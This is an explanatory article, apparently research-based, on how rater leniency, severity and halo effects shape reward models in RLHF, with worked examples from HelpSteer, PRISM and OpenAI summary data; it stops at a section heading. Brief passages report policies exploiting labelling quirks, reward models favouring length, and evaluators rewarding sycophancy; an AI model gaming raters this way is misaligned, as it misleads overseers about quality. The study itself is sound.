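# Leniency, halo and outlier bias in turning human feedback into reward signals

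## How do ratings and written comments become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate answers that people have written. After both steps it can still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, and writing more answers for it to copy is slow and expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two finished answers than to write an ideal one. So developers hire people, or ask volunteers, to judge the model's responses, and train the model to produce more of what these people liked. The people who judge are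 called raters, or in many papers annotators or labelers.

Developers combine feedback from many raters into one training target (aggregation), and the raters' habits can affect the result. Some people score generously or harshly regardless of the response (leniency and severity). A rater who likes a response overall, or likes one striking thing about it, may also score it higher on largely unrelated qualities (the halo effect). Occasionally, one rating or one rater is far from all the others on the same responses (an outlier), which may be a mistake or the only careful judgment in the set. Aggregation cancels out some of these effects but not others, depending on the form of the feedback and how developers combine it.

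### From one judgment to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described the whole process OpenAI used to teach a model to summarise Reddit posts. Raters first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. They then read the post, compared two summaries of it, and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The team published 64,832 such comparisons.

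From these comparisons the team trained a reward model. They took a language model that already wrote summaries and added a new output layer that produces a single number for a post and a summary. Training adjusts the model until the summary that the rater preferred tends to get the higher number. The final step concerns another model, the policy, which is the one that people will eventually use. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The full reward has a penalty in it:

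reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the summary under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

The penalty grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, and β sets the penalty's strength. Without it, the policy could produce texts unlike any the raters had compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation.

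During that last step, the score comes only from the reward model. If the reward model has learned one of the raters' habits along with their judgment of quality, the algorithm will push the policy towards that habit as strongly as towards quality.

### Scores, comparisons and critiques

A score is the simplest kind of feedback to train on. For HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, raters scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a reward model to output five numbers, one for each quality, with a squared-error loss:

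loss = (predicted score − rater's score)²

Suppose three raters give a response 2, 3 and 4 for helpfulness. A prediction of 3 has a total squared error of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and a prediction of 2.5 has a total of 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.75. The best prediction is 3 because the mean always minimises squared error. A developer who uses squared error as the loss has therefore chosen to average the raters, even if nobody computes an average beforehand.

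A comparison has no number attached to either response, so the developer needs a model of how hidden rewards turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose two responses to the same prompt have rewards r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is about 0.31 if the rater picks A and about 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training on many such pairs moves the rewards apart or together until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones.

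Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the difference at 1 and the loss unchanged, as does adding any other amount that depends only on the prompt. As Wang and colleagues note, Bradley–Terry rewards are therefore meaningful only for comparing responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained on scores instead has a fixed scale, on which a 3 for a poem should mean the same as a 3 for a recipe. This is convenient, but it also lets each rater's own idea of a 3 affect the reward.

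Scores and comparisons mostly agree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released comparisons that raters had made alongside the HelpSteer2 scores. The strength of the preference between two responses correlated at 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters' combined judgment still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons record differences that a five-step scale is too coarse to show.

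A critique is a rater's free-text comment on what is good or bad in a response. It doesn't provide a number for computing a loss, so a model is usually trained to write the comment itself, given the prompt and the response. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, trained a feedback model this way and used another model to edit responses based on its comments. A generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving its verdict, can learn from the same kind of text. The HelpSteer3 comments also contain a rough score, since raters had to begin each one by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful.

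Comparisons can also train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to write the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the policy itself. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore use the comparisons to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one.

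### What the usual loss throws away

Each training example in the Bradley–Terry loss consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which one the rater preferred. The examples don't identify the rater, and DPO uses the same examples. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism, so it doesn't matter who supplied the label.

Suppose four raters compare A and B, and three choose A. The best-fitting difference in reward is log 3, about 1.10, because sigmoid(1.10) = 0.75. The loss would lead to the same difference if all four raters were unsure and each would pick A three times in four on repeated asking, or if three firmly preferred A and the fourth just as firmly preferred B. Hesitation and disagreement therefore look identical when the data doesn't identify the raters. Some researchers do account for differences between raters, usually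 by multiplying the reward difference by a reliability number for each rater. Liu and colleagues consider a fixed number restrictive, since the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly.

Developers usually discard the strength of the preference too. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) reviews the procedures behind OpenAI's summaries and its WebGPT system, Anthropic's work on a helpful and harmless assistant, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. All of these projects asked raters for graded preferences, on scales with several steps in each direction, then reduced these to two or three categories for the loss. In most of the projects, the resulting target is the share of raters who prefer response A among those who prefer either response, which leaves out ties (or near-ties, if the developers set a threshold). WebGPT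 instead counts a tie as half a vote for each response.

If five raters mark a pair +4, +1, +1, 0 and −4, where plus means that A is better, three of the four raters with a preference choose A, so the target is 0.75 when the tie is dropped. Counting the tie as half a vote gives 3.5 / 5 = 0.70. Neither target would change if the +4 were +1 or the −4 were −1, so the strength of each preference is lost. Training in effect averages votes. When only one rater has labelled each pair, as with most of OpenAI's summary comparisons, the averaging happens across similar pairs as the reward model fits them all together.

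Kagrecha and colleagues think that reducing a score to a plus or a minus wastes information. One reason is that when a developer knows a rater is habitually harsh, exactly how negative that rater's score is helps predict how positive other raters will be, and a plus or a minus doesn't preserve that detail. To test the general idea, they collected answers on an 11-point scale from 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to 1,020 questions about social attitudes. They then trained a small neural network to predict the opinions of one half of the group from the answers of some people in the other half. With the answers grouped into five steps and a measure of success modelled on the RLHF losses, the network needed about 29% fewer people than simple averaging to reach the same accuracy. These were survey answers rather than judgments of AI responses, and nobody trained a reward model on them, so the saving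 in a real RLHF project is still unknown.

Wang and colleagues tried two losses that keep the grades. One, which they credit to the Llama 2 team, requires a wider gap in reward when the rater's preference is stronger, so that team did not always discard the grades, despite its place on the list above. The other, the "scaled" loss, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, so a pair with the strongest preference counts as if it occurred three times in the data. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and the wider-gap loss both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. The gain is small, and largely the same Nvidia group declared the benchmark no longer relevant the following year.

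Grading the strength of a preference also reintroduces raters' habits into the reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used a later and larger set of comparisons, found that raters from one staffing company mostly called a response "better", while those from another clustered near a draw. The companies may have trained their raters differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts on which the responses differed less; the data don't show which. This difference in strength hardly matters with a plus-or-minus loss, but the scaled loss gives twice the weight to a group that habitually says "better" where others say "slightly better".

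### Random and systematic error

The simplest way to write down what a rater adds to a score is this rating equation:

score = quality of the response + rater's offset + noise

The offset is how far this rater's scores sit above or below a common scale. It is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one, and it stays the same from one response to the next. The noise is random error that changes each time, from causes such as a slip of the mouse, a missed sentence or a bad mood. Averaging shrinks the noise. If it is typically 0.8 points on one score, it is about 0.4 on the mean of four independent scores and 0.2 on the mean of sixteen.

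Averaging may not remove systematic error, because the error shifts scores in the same direction each time. If one lenient rater with an offset of +0.5 gives sixteen scores, the mean is still half a point too high. Using sixteen different raters helps if some are lenient and others severe, because their offsets partly cancel. But if all sixteen had the same training and share that +0.5 offset, the mean is still half a point too high, although it looks more precise than a single score.

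OpenAI's summary comparisons give a rough idea of how much averaging helps. Stiennon and colleagues found that single raters agreed with the researchers' own choice 72% of the time, and that the most common choice among three raters agreed 77% of the time. If three raters each had a 72% chance of being right, made independent mistakes and faced equally hard pairs, their majority vote would be right about 81% of the time. The shortfall is equally consistent with raters sharing some of their mistakes and with some pairs being harder than others. The researchers were also an unreliable standard, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one subset of the data.

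*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains a clearer candidate for systematic error. After combining three raters' judgments of each pair, the team found that the second response won in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Perhaps stronger models happened to supply more of the second responses, or perhaps raters favour whichever response they read last. In the second case, averaging would not remove the bias because all three raters would share it.

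Checking the trained policy with the same raters won't expose such an error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, warns that training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and that good marks from the same pool of people show that it has learned to please them. Something like this happened in that project, which, according to Stiennon and colleagues, produced summaries that its raters thought were good but its researchers thought were fairly poor.

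The rating equation assumes that a response has the same quality for everyone. This is reasonable for a question about a capital city but doubtful for one about abortion. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought out contested topics and gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. They also concede that numerical scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, which is why the equation includes an offset.

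### Four datasets that recur

Much of the public evidence comes from a few collections of ratings, and the differences between them determine which biases researchers can look for in each.

| Dataset | Who rated | Scale | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Freelancers and staff of labelling firms, usually one per pair | Nine-point comparison; for evaluation, 1–7 on four qualities | Readings of each summary, written before seeing the post |
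| HelpSteer2 (Wang and colleagues) | About 1,000 people in the US, at least three per response | 0–4 on five qualities | A reason for each preference, in the companion set of comparisons |
| HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | Over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries, three to five per response | Five-level verdict on helpfulness that opens each comment | 50 to 250 words on each response |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 people from 75 countries, each rating their own conversations | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1–100 with the number hidden | One comment on each conversation, 29 words on average |

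Both HelpSteer datasets include only the ratings of the three raters who agreed most with one another on each response, so the published data show less disagreement than the raters had. PRISM keeps the disagreement and links every score to a pseudonymous code for the person who gave it, which is one reason researchers still use it. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, uses it to study how to adapt models to individual users. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and got fresh responses, so two of them almost never scored the same text. A low average can therefore come from a harsh participant or from one who happened to get bad answers. HelpSteer2 has several raters on every response, but about a thousand people shared the work, so any two of them seldom scored the same set of responses.

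## When does a lenient or severe rater change the reward?

A low score can come from a harsh rater or a poor response. Psychologists faced this problem long before RLHF, when employers and armies began to rank people by their supervisors' ratings. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the vocabulary to the 1920s. Kingsbury wrote of "high-low raters" in 1922. Kneeland seems to have introduced "lenient" in 1929 for raters who scored well above the midpoint of the scale, and Ford added "severe" in 1931 for those who stayed near the bottom.

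Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found that they defined leniency in several incompatible ways. Some articles compared a rating with what the person truly deserved, which nobody can observe. Others compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. That works only if the average employee belongs at the midpoint, and employers select and train people to be better than that. The same objection applies to AI, since a rater who mostly gives a good model 6 out of 7 may be accurate rather than lenient.

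For feedback on AI models, leniency and severity are best defined relative to other raters. A lenient rater scores the same responses higher than other raters would, and a severe rater scores them lower. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the terms this way. It also describes central tendency, the habit of using only the middle of the scale, such as 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Saal and colleagues warn against confusing central tendency with a narrow range in general, since a rater who gives only 6s and 7s also uses a narrow range, but leniently. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) adds differential severity, where a rater is harsher on some of the people or things being rated than on others.

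### The lean towards positive feedback

A relative definition misses any generosity that all raters share, and some evidence suggests that people are generous as a group. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake, using only rewards between −1 and +1. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most participants already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so the robot's improvement alone doesn't explain the result. Several said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have given up on negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

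Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot moving an object. The robot clearly failed in half of them, but participants gave more positive than negative feedback. The average ratio of positive to negative was 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one, though this difference was not statistically significant. Some of the positive feedback may have been deserved, because a failed attempt can contain good movements. Eggers et al. also cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept rewarding a program that was terrible at Tetris.

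Feedback varies with the trainer and with the learner's history. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, cites work in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions, some mainly punished mistakes and some did little of either. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), crowdworkers taught a virtual dog that had behaved badly, passably or well in its first two attempts, then judged the same action in the same situation. Their feedback averaged +9.8 if the dog had been bad before and −18.3 if it had been passable, so people seem to have judged improvement as well as the action.

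Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) say in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that developers should expect the positive lean in RLHF as well. They are extrapolating, since the experiments above used robots and games. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied ratings on a seven-point scale that OpenAI had collected to evaluate summaries. Most raters rarely used the low scores and often gave a 7, either because the summaries were good or because the raters couldn't tell the levels apart.

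A bias towards leniency or severity that all raters share does more harm when training a robot than a chat model. A robot that gets a small positive reward at each step can collect more reward by circling forever than by finishing the task, which Eggers and colleagues describe as a "positive reward circuit". A chat model usually gets one reward for a whole response, and raising every response's reward by the same amount doesn't change which ones training favours. In RLHF, the problem comes mostly from raters who differ in how lenient or severe they are.

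### Two raters and two responses

Suppose two responses answer the same prompt, on a scale from 1 to 7. Response A deserves a 3 and response B deserves a 4. A lenient rater has an offset of +2 and a severe rater has an offset of −1, and for simplicity neither makes random errors. The true gap between the responses is 1 point in favour of B, but the recorded gap depends on who scores what:

| Who scores A | Who scores B | Score of A | Score of B | Recorded gap (B − A) |
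|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | Lenient rater | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Severe rater | Severe rater | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Both (mean) | Both (mean) | 3.5 | 4.5 | +1 |
| Lenient rater | Severe rater | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Severe rater | Lenient rater | 2 | 6 | +4 |

When the lenient rater sees only A and the severe rater sees only B, the order reverses. In the opposite arrangement the order is right, but B looks far better than it is. The general rule follows from subtracting one score from the other:

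recorded gap = true gap + (mean offset of B's raters − mean offset of A's raters)

The offsets cancel exactly when the two means in the bracket are equal. They are always equal if the same people score both responses, however lenient or severe those people are. In the reversed case the bracket is −1 − 2 = −3, so a gap of +1 becomes −2.

Turning scores into comparisons doesn't remove the problem if the pairs mix raters. Suppose a developer builds a preference pair from the lenient rater's 5 for A and the severe rater's 3 for B. The pair records that A won, although both raters would have chosen B, and the Bradley–Terry loss treats it like any real choice. A developer can avoid this by pairing only scores from the same person, but that requires knowing who gave each score. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, points out that HelpSteer2 comes with combined scores and no record of the individual raters,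 so an outside developer can't check whether the same people scored both responses in a pair.

Random assignment is a weaker safeguard. If a coin toss decides which of the two raters scores each response, the four single-rater rows of the table are equally likely, and one of the four reverses the order. But the recorded gap averages (1 + 1 − 2 + 4) / 4 = 1, which is correct, so a reward model that fits many similar pairs can still learn the right difference. Severity then acts like the random noise in the rating equation, and collecting more ratings can reduce its effect. More ratings don't help if the lenient rater always gets responses like A, because the average gap stays at −2.

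The effect also depends on whether the imbalance follows the prompts or the responses. Suppose the lenient rater scores every response to requests for poems, and the severe rater scores every response to requests for code. Poems then get 3 extra points relative to code, but the gap between two poems for the same prompt is still right. The imbalance matters if the developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only responses that scored at least 4 for further training. The reward model might also learn to associate the extra points with features such as rhyme or a playful tone, and reward them where nobody asked for a poem.

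### How raters and responses come to be matched

In many projects, raters can't be assigned fully at random. Someone who doesn't read Korean can't score Korean responses, so the raters in each language are largely different people, and only bilingual raters score responses in more than one language. Raters are also divided by field if the developer wants specialists in medicine, law or programming. Staffing companies divide the work further, and the two groups of HelpSteer3 raters described earlier may have had different prompts as well as different habits.

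These imbalances mostly depend on the prompt. Imbalances that depend on the response are more likely to arise over time, because developers often collect feedback in rounds and each round may use a newer version of the model. If raters get harsher as they get used to better answers, like the people who taught the virtual dog, a response from the third round will score lower than an equally good one from the first. Pooling the rounds would then underrate whatever the newer model does differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the related possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels and, through them, the trained model. Its framework is meant for auditing this, so it isn't evidence that the effect is large.

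*Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, a note on a 2012 analysis by Hung and Wang, describes raters who evaluated employees in different departments. The raters' severity changed unpredictably over time, but the same rater was always the most severe. If the departments have equally good employees, those under that rater always get lower ratings. A developer who gives each rater a separate batch of responses recreates this arrangement.

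People who use a chat product choose what to ask for and whether to react at all. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in a live product, found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions by recognising the type of use, without assessing the response's quality. Some of this variation may have reflected real differences in quality between uses, but recognising the use doesn't help to improve any particular response. People also often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then reacted to the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. After a failed experiment, the team kept these reward models out of direct reinforcement learning and used their scores only to help rank candidate responses.

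Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of OpenAI's summary evaluations is the closest thing to a direct demonstration with paid raters. They used a statistical model, explained in a later section, that estimates the quality of each summary and the severity of each rater together. Most of the 15 raters were close to average, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. T5 had the highest raw mean score of the AI models. After adjusting for rater severity, they found that two models OpenAI had trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. They conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

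There are reasons to be cautious about the new ranking. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so much of their severity should already have cancelled out. The team also fitted the statistical model separately for each source of summaries because it couldn't estimate one that included them all, so the adjusted scores may not share a common zero point. It calls the work a proof of concept. The scores were for evaluating finished models, so the analysis doesn't show that severity changed a reward model.

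The size of offsets probably depends a lot on training. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied exam-research methods to AI models that grade essays. In a set of English school essays, two trained human raters differed in severity by only about 1% of the scale. On a Portuguese exam scored from 0 to 1,000, twelve AI graders differed by up to 219 points, though their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding 200 points to every score doesn't change a correlation, so a developer who checks raters only by correlation will not notice even a very severe one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish doubt that the reassuring result for exam raters carries over to AI projects, which often hire crowdworkers or specialists for short periods and train them less.

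### Thresholds, ceilings and stretched scales

Having the same raters score both responses is no longer enough to cancel the offsets when the developer, or the scale itself, groups the scores into coarser categories.

Suppose a developer asks for approval instead of a score, and each rater approves anything they would score at 4 or more. The lenient rater would give A a 5 and B a 6, so approves both. The severe rater would give A a 2 and B a 3, so approves neither. A and B tie with one approval each, even though both raters judged both responses and thought B was better. If the lenient rater sees only A and the severe rater sees only B, A is approved and B is rejected, which reverses the order as before.

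An offset moves a rater's bar for approval. The lenient rater approves everything that deserves at least a 2, because 2 + 2 = 4, while the severe rater requires a 5. If two responses both fall between these bars, the lenient rater approves both and the severe rater rejects both, so their labels don't show which response is better. Adding raters with different levels of severity helps. A third rater with no offset has a bar of 4, so they approve B and reject A, and the approval rates become 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. With many raters whose bars are spread across the scale, the share of approvals can recover the order of the responses, provided that the same mix of raters judges each one.

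Real approval data seldom come with that guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for Meta's AI chatbot, trained on a million examples labelled 1 if the user had given the response a "Love" reaction and 0 if not. Reacting was optional and required a long press on the response. A user who never reacts therefore looks like an extremely severe rater, and one who often gives "Love" reactions looks like a lenient one. The examples contain the conversation and the label but nothing to identify the user. The team also repeated positive examples until they made up 10% of the data. This raises the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction for every response without favouring one response over another, so it matters much less than differences between users.

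The ends of the scale have a similar effect to a threshold. On a five-point scale, a lenient rater who would otherwise give A a 5 and B a 6 has to give both a 5, so the gap disappears from the rater's scores. Repeated 7s like those in OpenAI's summary ratings may hide differences for this reason, and subtracting an estimate of the rater's leniency wouldn't recover them.

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Adding a slope to the rating equation allows for this:

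score = rater's offset + rater's slope × quality of the response + noise

If one rater has a slope of 2 and another a slope of 0.5, a true gap of 1 between A and B becomes 2 points in the first rater's scores and 0.5 points in the second's. Subtracting one score from the other removes each rater's offset but not the slope. If the loss weights each pair by its score gap, the first rater counts four times as much as the second.

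Averaging raw scores has the same weakness. Suppose three cautious raters each give A a 4 and B a 5, and a fourth, who likes to use the whole scale, gives A a 7 and B a 2. The mean is 4.75 for A and 4.25 for B, so A wins, but a majority vote would choose B. Which result is better depends on whether the fourth rater has seen something important or just habitually exaggerates, and eight scores aren't enough to tell. A developer would need more of the fourth rater's scores, and could then rescale them.

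### What comparisons remove and what they keep

Asking raters to compare two responses avoids much of the effect of leniency and severity. A lenient rater and a severe rater who prefer the same response will both choose it, and neither has to decide what a score of 4 means. Metz and colleagues also expect comparisons to depend less on circumstances, because the rater always has a second response as a reference point.

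Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested both scoring and pairwise comparison on the same set of paintings, rather than on AI responses. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. The same experts also compared pairs of these paintings. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's W, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

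A likely reason for the advantage of comparisons in this experiment is that five levels are too few for 50 paintings. Many paintings end up tied, while a comparison can separate two that would both get a 4. The removal of leniency and severity can't explain the advantage, because adding 2 points to all of an expert's scores leaves that expert's ranking unchanged, so the measure ignores offsets in both formats. Offsets do matter when data is pooled from different raters, so the advantage there could be larger than this experiment shows.

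Comparisons lose the absolute level. A pair that deserves 1 and 2 produces the same record as a pair that deserves 6 and 7, so the developer learns which response is better but not whether either is acceptable. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by choosing paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on and using them as fixed points. They then fitted the comparisons around these points with two ranking methods. The two methods' results differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale with the fixed points, and by 0.282 without them.

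Comparisons also preserve preferences that depend on the response rather than on the rater's scale. Suppose both raters give response A 2 undeserved points because it is longer. The lenient rater would now give A a 7 and B a 6, and the severe rater would give them a 4 and a 3. Both would also choose A in a direct comparison. Subtracting one score from the other removes the raters' offsets of +2 and −1, but the bonus for length stays because only A gets it. Metz and colleagues list a bias towards long or expert-seeming outputs among those already observed with language models.

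Who the raters are still matters when they compare responses. Jha studied the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of responses. In the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, which general leniency or severity can't explain. Some of these reversals would happen by chance even between groups hired in the same way, since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all the pairs in the dataset.

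These reversals had little effect on averages. When Jha ranked the six AI models in the dataset, the experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels gave the same order. But he estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, changing the raters would change the order 86% of the time. He also suspects that reversals affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from the label on each pair, but he didn't train one to test this.

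## What is the halo effect, and how much of it is error?

During the First World War, the US Army had officers rate the men under them on physique, intelligence, leadership, character and general value to the service. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) found the correlations between these ratings "too high and too even". For three of the raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* repeats his figures for a judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. This judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike concluded that raters couldn't treat a person as a set of separate qualities, and that their opinion of the whole man spread over each quality like a halo.

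These figures don't show how much of the correlation was error, because intelligent officers may really be better leaders. Psychologists call the real correlation between qualities true halo, and the part that comes from the rater's impression halo error. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) pooled 90 years of studies to separate the two. It estimated that halo error inflated the correlations between job qualities by 33% in supervisors' ratings and by 63% in colleagues' ratings. A true correlation of 0.50 would therefore appear as 0.67 when supervisors did the rating and 0.82 when colleagues did. After correction for halo error and other measurement errors, a single general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance (a measure of how much scores differ). This is a large true halo, meaning that people who are good at one part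 of a job tend to be good at the rest.

Psychologists disagree about how useful the concept of halo is. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition of it. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, reviewed the traditional view that halo error is common, inflates correlations and does harm, and judged every major element of that view wrong or problematic. They proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research, because researchers had not managed to separate true halo from halo error.

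### How an impression creates a correlation

Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, compared three explanations: a general impression shifts every score, one salient quality does so, or the rater can't tell the qualities apart. They found the general impression the most defensible. It adds one term to the rating equation:

score on a quality = true quality + rater's offset + rater's overall impression of that response + noise

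Unlike the offset, the impression changes from one response to the next, but it affects all the qualities of a given response.

Suppose correctness and clarity are unrelated in a set of responses, the rater's impression is unrelated to either, and all three have a variance of 1. If there is no noise, the variance of each score is 1 + 1 = 2. The two scores have only the impression in common, so their correlation is 1 / 2 = 0.5, although the true correlation is 0. The rater's offset doesn't affect the correlation.

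Suppose four raters score every response and the developer averages their scores. If their impressions are independent, the variance of the average impression is 1/4, and the correlation falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. With nine raters it would be 0.1. But if all four have the same impression of each response, the correlation stays at 0.5. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of one rater's dislike of jokes, but it does little to reduce the effect of a confident tone or a tidy layout if it impresses nearly everyone.

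Job ratings give some idea of how much scores depend on the individual rater. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used two datasets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager received ratings on three qualities from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also gave a self-rating. The individual rater's tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one dataset and 53% in the other. The manager's performance accounted for only 21% and 25%, and random error 11% and 18%.

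The rater's share includes more than halo error. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, explain that it covers whatever makes one person's ratings rise and fall together without matching other people's ratings. When managers have different raters, leniency has this effect too, because a lenient boss gives a manager high scores on everything, just as a boss with a good impression of the manager does. Some of the share may be accurate, since a boss may have seen work that nobody else saw.

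Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues warn in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* that Scullen and colleagues' statistical method can give misleading results. Still, Hoffman and colleagues got a similar rater share of 57.6% with a different method, and later work by Jackson and others put it above 49% for supervisors' ratings. The share due to general performance is much less certain, ranging from 3.5% to 24% in studies that Jackson and colleagues compare. None of these percentages should be carried over to AI responses, because a boss may have known a manager for years, while a rater may have read a response for only a few minutes.

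### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether something similar happens with AI responses. Crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error. Four AI models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. Different crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. The estimate covers only errors that crowdworkers spotted.

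A second experiment suggests that they missed many. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative and persuasive way, or in a cautious and uncertain one, and collected 1,500 new texts in these and other styles. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows how many texts had factual errors according to each group, leaving out refusals:

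| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three groups, the assertive texts had the most factual errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers'. The researchers found errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers in assertive texts, but less than twice as often in cautious ones. Cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they had fewer errors, but this doesn't explain why crowdworkers missed so many more errors in the assertive ones. The crowdworkers' counts were probably low overall partly because the team kept only the most common answer for each text, so an error that only one of four people noticed would not be counted.

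More recent human data mostly record which of two responses people prefer, so they can show that a feature sways people but not that it shifts their scores for a separate quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose responses altered to be sycophantic about 50% of the time, while AI evaluators chose them about 75–85% of the time. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of responses that differed in markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They preferred the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, but 60 is too few to rule out chance. Four of the five AI judges nearly always preferred the formatted version. People may therefore be harder to sway with style than the experiment on assertiveness suggests. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also found that reward models differed clearly from people in how much they favoured jargon and vague answers.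 A stylistic bias in a reward model may therefore be much stronger than any bias in the people who rated the responses.

### The five qualities in HelpSteer2

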